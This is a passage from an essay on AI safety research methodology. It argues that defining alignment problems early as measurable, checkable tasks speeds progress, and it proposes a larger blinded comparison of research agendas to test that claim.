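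Some organisations already treat defining problems as research. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the institute's research agenda, calls for turning conceptual problems in alignment into measurable tasks, including tests for behaviour that people can't efficiently oversee. AI systems may eventually help with this. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI will have, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. If either succeeded, clearly defined problems might not stay scarce for long.

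### What an early definition buys

Defining a problem early makes mistakes easier to find. With an early definition, researchers found flaws in seven of the nine image defences, and they can reject a bad proposal for the diamond vault without running it. When the definition also comes with a trustworthy score that is easy to compute, people or AI systems can try hundreds of methods in a few days.

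The vault problem is also carefully defined, so the definition alone can't explain why progress on the ten measurable failures was so much faster. The more important difference seems to be whether anyone can check the answer. People can't check it for the vault, and a clearer description of the problem doesn't change that. A definition also can't guarantee that the problem matters, as people working on tiny changes to images discovered.

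Three examples chosen for their differences can't establish how often the approach succeeds. Even with a random sample of three and one success, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91% (95% confidence interval). Problems that are easy to define may also be easier to solve for other reasons, so a higher success rate wouldn't show that defining the problem first caused it.

A larger comparison could start with all the research agendas listed in a given year, such as the roughly 70 in Arb Research's 2025 review. Independent readers could grade how precisely each agenda stated its problem. Five years later, a different group, who had not seen those grades, could judge which agendas had reduced a real danger. They would need to compare agendas of similar difficulty, and they would probably disagree about what counts as success. But the comparison would cover more than three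 cases, and nobody would have chosen them after learning how they turned out.
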